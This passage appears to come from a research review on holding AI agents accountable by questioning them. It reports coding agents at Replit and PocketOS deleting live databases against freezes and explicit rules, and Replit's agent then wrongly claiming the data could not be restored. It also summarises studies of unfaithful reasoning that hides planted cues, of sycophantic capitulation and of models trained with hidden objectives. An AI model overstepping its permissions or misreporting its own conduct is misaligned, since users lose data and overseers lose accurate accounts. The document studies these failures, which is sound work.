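None of these experiments asked people to question an agent about what it had already done. The classifiers had no goals, the conversations about black holes concerned general knowledge, and the planner's answers described what was possible. A direct test of Cranefield and colleagues' claim would explain an agent's own past actions, keeping the content of the explanation the same while varying how people received it.

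The stopped rover would do. Researchers could take the log of its run and write an answer to every question that an operator might reasonably ask. They could then assign people at random to four groups:

- Short report: they read one message that gives the main reason for the stop.
- Everything at once: they read all the prepared answers, arranged under headings.
- On request: they ask questions and receive the matching answers, word for word.
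- Another person's questions: they each read the answers that one member of the on-request group received, in the same order.

A language model could match each typed question to a prepared answer, much as Fouilhé and colleagues' system matches questions to goals. It should not rewrite the answers, because differences in wording could then also explain the results.

If people who ask their own questions do better than people who read everything at once, the benefit could come from having less to read or from choosing what to read. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities using the group given another person's questions, because both people in each pair see the same text but only one of them chose it. If both do equally well, a designer could use past conversations to find out which answers people need and put them in a single report. If the person who chose the questions does better,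 either the right reasons to give vary from one asker to another, as Cranefield and colleagues expect, or asking helps people learn. Giving some people the questions of a partner with the same expectations about the rover would help to distinguish these two explanations.

The rover should sometimes be wrong. It might stop in one run because the ground was dangerous, in another because a sensor was faulty, and in a third because its program lacked a necessary plan. The researchers would then remove the explanations and test participants' understanding by asking them to predict what the rover would do at the next waypoint. To test whether participants could hold the rover to account, the researchers would also ask them whether the stop was justified and whether to repair the sensor, rewrite the program or leave the rover alone.

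Such an experiment would need about 160 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference, if scores varied as much as they did on Fichtel and colleagues' true-or-false test. Four groups would require about 640 people, roughly twice as many as Fichtel and colleagues recruited online.

Researchers should also include participants who ask no questions in the analysis. Fouilhé and colleagues excluded participants who never used the explanation interface, which is reasonable for testing the interface but makes it impossible to tell how often people would ignore it. An operator with other work to do may ask no questions, and would then learn less from an agent that waits for them than from a short report.

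## Language-model agents under questioning: tests and incident reports

In the rover experiment, the researchers could be sure every answer was true because they would write the answers from the log. It is much harder to be sure of this for an agent built on a language model, a program that generates text one piece at a time using patterns it learned in training. The agent's log records what happened, but it has no list of conditions like the guards on the rover's plans.

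*SIRCA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in language-model agents, sorts the log into four kinds of step: the agent's written reasoning, its replies, later messages from the user, and tool calls (instructions to other programs, such as a command to delete a file) paired with their results. From these entries a reader can establish which command the agent ran and what result it got, but not what it believed at the time. Unlike the rover's list of beliefs, a language-model agent's notes are only more text for the model to read, and they can contradict each other. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* compares emails that several agents sent with the notes they kept. One agent's notes contained another agent's claim of outside support and a rejection that contradicted it.

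When someone asks such an agent "why did you do that?", the model generates new text from the conversation so far rather than looking up a stored reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model, given the same input, can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. Cranefield and colleagues require a valid reply to depend on the trace, but generating a reply this way doesn't guarantee that. Fouilhé and colleagues avoided the problem by having a conventional planner supply the facts, which isn't possible when the language model did the planning itself.

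A series of questions helps an operator understand an agent's behaviour only if the answers are faithful to what caused it. If they aren't, each new answer gives the operator another plausible reason to believe something false.

### Planting a cue

Researchers rarely know why a model gave a particular answer, so a common test creates the cause deliberately:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
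2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to B.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such cues could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

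Young (2026) reviews this history in *Lie to Me* and extends the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Cues that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer had the lowest rate, at 35.5%.

An operator may never see a model's reasoning, so what appears in the final answer also matters. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a cue, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to that cue.

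| Where words related to the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In 67% of these cases, the final answer contained no sign of the cue. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't mention it in any of its 819 answers, although related words appeared in 93% of its reasoning.

These figures depend on how researchers recognise an acknowledgement. A word search can miss paraphrases and count words such as "pattern" or "source" used for other reasons. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look more closely at option B, and the arguments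 it then wrote might determine its answer.

These results are also limited as evidence about accountability because nobody asked the models about the cue. The rates show how often a model mentions the cue unprompted, and its answer may be different if an account-taker asks whether the professor's opinion made a difference.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

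Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from health, business and ethics:

1. The model under test answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees that answer and a similar case, such as a patient who differs only in age. It predicts what the first model will answer.
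3. The second model makes another prediction with the explanation available.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and $A$ is the proportion of correct predictions, with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is 6 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 0.2. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with NSG scores between 0.11 and 0.37.

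However, between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models that read them then made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

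Here, a second question, which posed a new case, revealed something that the first answer had hidden. Asking for further explanation of the principle might only have produced a better defence of it.

These explanations also help people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people predicted a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions more accurately after seeing its explanation than before. In a parallel test with models making the predictions, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. This is encouraging for accountability, since people who hold an agent to account usually question it after it has acted. But the questions tested general knowledge, and the models didn't have to explain anything they had done.

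### Changing the prompt to find the cause

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of behaviour that nobody planted in the model. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to find the cause.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a script containing a function called "randomNum". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. The parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range, although the code didn't use them that way. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

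Another investigation examined why a model had invented a file name for a tool call. The prompt included a rule to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone given this explanation could act on it, but the person to talk to would be whoever wrote the rule.

A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, so running an experiment may often be a better follow-up than asking another question. The experiment requires a prompt that someone can edit and rerun safely. Testing an agent that deleted a database would require a realistic copy of its working environment, with no access to the real one.

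### Training models to describe themselves

Researchers can also train a model to follow a decision rule and then ask it to describe the rule. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to choose between flats, loans or holidays according to randomly generated weights. For example, a model might learn to value natural light in a flat more than quiet surroundings. The models could report these weights accurately, and further training improved their reports.

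OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess, after answering, if it had broken a rule. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports the results of five tests for hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, and falsely confessed to a hallucination in another 11%. It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but more than a fifth of its confessions were false. It also can't confess to an error it hasn't detected.

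Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't seen in training. Training them to give open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to someone questioning an agent, had mixed results. These explanations helped weaker models make predictions but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

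It is still unclear whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations led to better predictions of its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

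This disagreement affects who should be asked to explain a model's behaviour. If the model has no special access to its own reasons, an independent investigator with the same log could explain the behaviour just as well and would have less reason to defend it.

### Checking answers against internal activity

Another way to check a model's answers is to examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that simple measurements of this activity can reveal a model's final answer before it has written any reasoning. The researchers also altered the activity to push the model towards a different answer. When this made the answer wrong, the model sometimes invented facts to support it, and sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow from what it had written.

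Reasoning that a model writes before acting can still affect what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an agent that had to decide whether to move a log file. The researchers prepared two versions of the agent's history, one with the file locked and one with it unlocked, then swapped the reasoning that the model had written for each. The swap changed which files the agent moved, and the reasoning had a larger effect than the history.

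Unlike an explanation written afterwards, text written before an action may have helped cause it. An operator who wants to know the agent's reasons should therefore keep the earlier text, although the planted-cue tests show that it can be incomplete.

Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to a model that had to predict the effects of editing a prompt, and none improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues also note that Anthropic has used such tools on questions that nobody can check any other way, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it in writing. In its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company mostly hedged about how far to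 trust the results.

### Asking again

Most studies of repeated questioning challenge a model's factual answers. The user replies "are you sure?" or something similar without giving new information, and the researchers count how often the answer changes. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that such challenges turn correct answers into wrong ones, but neither challenging the model nor repeating the question corrects initially wrong answers.

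*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 11 challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The more aggressive wordings made the model more likely to agree with the user. Responses to challenges also vary by model. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), o3-mini almost never changed its answers when challenged, while Llama 3.1 changed its answers most often.

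Pressing a model can also help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that an empty challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before replying. Whether the model tends to correct itself or give in depends on the length of its reply. This may explain why studies that ask for short answers find so little benefit from pressing.

If models react in the same way to questions about their own conduct, an accusation is a poor way to investigate, because an agent might agree that it ignored an instruction whether or not it had. A neutral question is safer. Asking several fresh copies of the agent, each with the same log, would show whether the reason given changes from run to run. Agreement between the copies would be weak evidence that the reason is correct, because they could all make the same mistake.

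*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used follow-up questions on models trained to report hidden objectives. The questioner first asked the model to choose between saying that it was pursuing a secret objective and saying that it wasn't. If the model said it was, the questioner asked for details. Some conversations produced all the details and others only a third of them. In 10–30% of trials, the trained model also mentioned a decoy, so follow-up questions can produce false information as well as true information.

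### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

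The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with Replit's rollback function, but he later reported that the rollback had worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The agent's answer contradicted Replit's documentation, which, as The Stack points out, lists database changes among those a rollback reverses. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent's account. Trying the rollback was a better check than asking "are you sure?", because the result didn't depend on the agent's next answer.

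The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates a similar case to 24 April 2026. It involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

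When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the details because some came from the chatbot itself. The table compares what the two agents wrote with other evidence.

| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
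|---|---|
| Replit: it deleted the data | Replit's chief executive confirmed this |
| Replit: it panicked | A log can show the commands and the empty results, but not panic |
| Replit: a rollback was impossible | The rollback worked |
| PocketOS: nobody asked it to delete anything | Crane and Railway both say the same |
| PocketOS: it broke its rules | Crane says the rules it quoted match those of Cursor and the project |
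| PocketOS: it guessed that only staging would be affected | The published command shows which volume it deleted, but not what it expected |

The agents were mostly right about what they had done, though Replit's agent was wrong about whether the damage was permanent. The agents' explanations of why they did it are much harder to check.

The PocketOS agent's answer, as Crane quotes it, also leaves out much of what made the deletion so damaging. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine, valid for the whole account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface the agent used carried out deletions immediately and made the backups look unavailable. Crane initially restored a three-month-old copy, and Railway later recovered all the data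 from its systems.

### Checking an answer against the log

The PocketOS case can show what a more useful second question would look like. The agent's final command is public, but the rest of this log is invented:

1. The agent runs a program in staging and gets a credentials error.
2. It searches the project's files and finds an access token.
3. It asks Railway for a list of volumes. The result labels one of them "production".
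4. It deletes that volume.

The user asks why the agent deleted the volume. The agent replies that it assumed the volume belonged to staging and never checked. The user then asks which log entry, if any, identified the volume's environment before the deletion, rather than asking whether the agent is sure.

If the agent cites entry 3, it has corrected its first answer. If it replies that there was no such entry, the user can check the log and see that this is false. Either way, the user learns that the agent already had the information it needed. A new instruction to look up volumes before deleting them would therefore help little, and blocking the agent from deleting anything in production would be safer.

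If entry 3 were missing, the log would support the agent's statement that it hadn't checked, and an instruction to check might help. Either way, the log would not show that the agent had made an assumption about staging. The user could test for such an assumption by rerunning the agent from entry 3 in a safe copy of the system, with the label changed to "staging" in half the runs. If the agent deleted the volume equally often under both labels, a mistaken belief about the environment would be an unlikely explanation.

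The user could also have found entry 3 without the agent's help, but in a log with thousands of entries, an agent that points to the right one saves a lot of reading. The entry is still the evidence, and is equally good evidence whoever finds it.

### Who bears the consequences

Other parties, rather than the agents, bore the consequences. SFist (2025) reports that Replit offered Lemkin a refund and promised to separate development databases from live ones. People arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the rentals. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the interface the agent used.

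An agent's apology doesn't change its trained weights, so it may do the same thing again in a new conversation unless someone changes its instructions, permissions or training. Cranefield and colleagues wanted an accountable agent to be able to change its own plans after a dialogue, but in these two cases the companies made the changes.

Bovens's definition assumes that the party who explains its conduct is also the party who may face consequences. With these agents, the two come apart. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that connecting agents and tools doesn't by itself establish who is responsible for each part of a task. At PocketOS, at least four companies had some control over the outcome:

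| Question | Who is best placed to answer | Who could prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Which command did the agent run? | The agent, or anyone with the log | PocketOS, by restricting the agent's access |
| Why did the token allow deletions? | Railway | Railway, by making limited tokens easier to choose |
| Why didn't the rule against destructive commands stop the agent? | Cursor | Cursor, by enforcing the rule outside the model |
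| Why did the model choose to delete a volume? | Anthropic, which trained it, after running experiments | Anthropic, by changing its training |

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, contacted lawyers and left the model's part in the deletion for a later article. The agent blamed only itself, which could mislead someone questioning it, because a fluent confession seems to settle who was at fault even when it covers only the agent's part. In July 2026, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") reported another such confession, from Claude Opus 5, which had mistaken a live database for a test one.

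The model that answers questions about an action may not be the one that took it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety mechanism had downgraded the user's model to Opus 4.8 before the deletion. The downgrade may have contributed to the deletion. The user could ask either model why the switch happened, but Anthropic designed the mechanism and is the only party that can change it.
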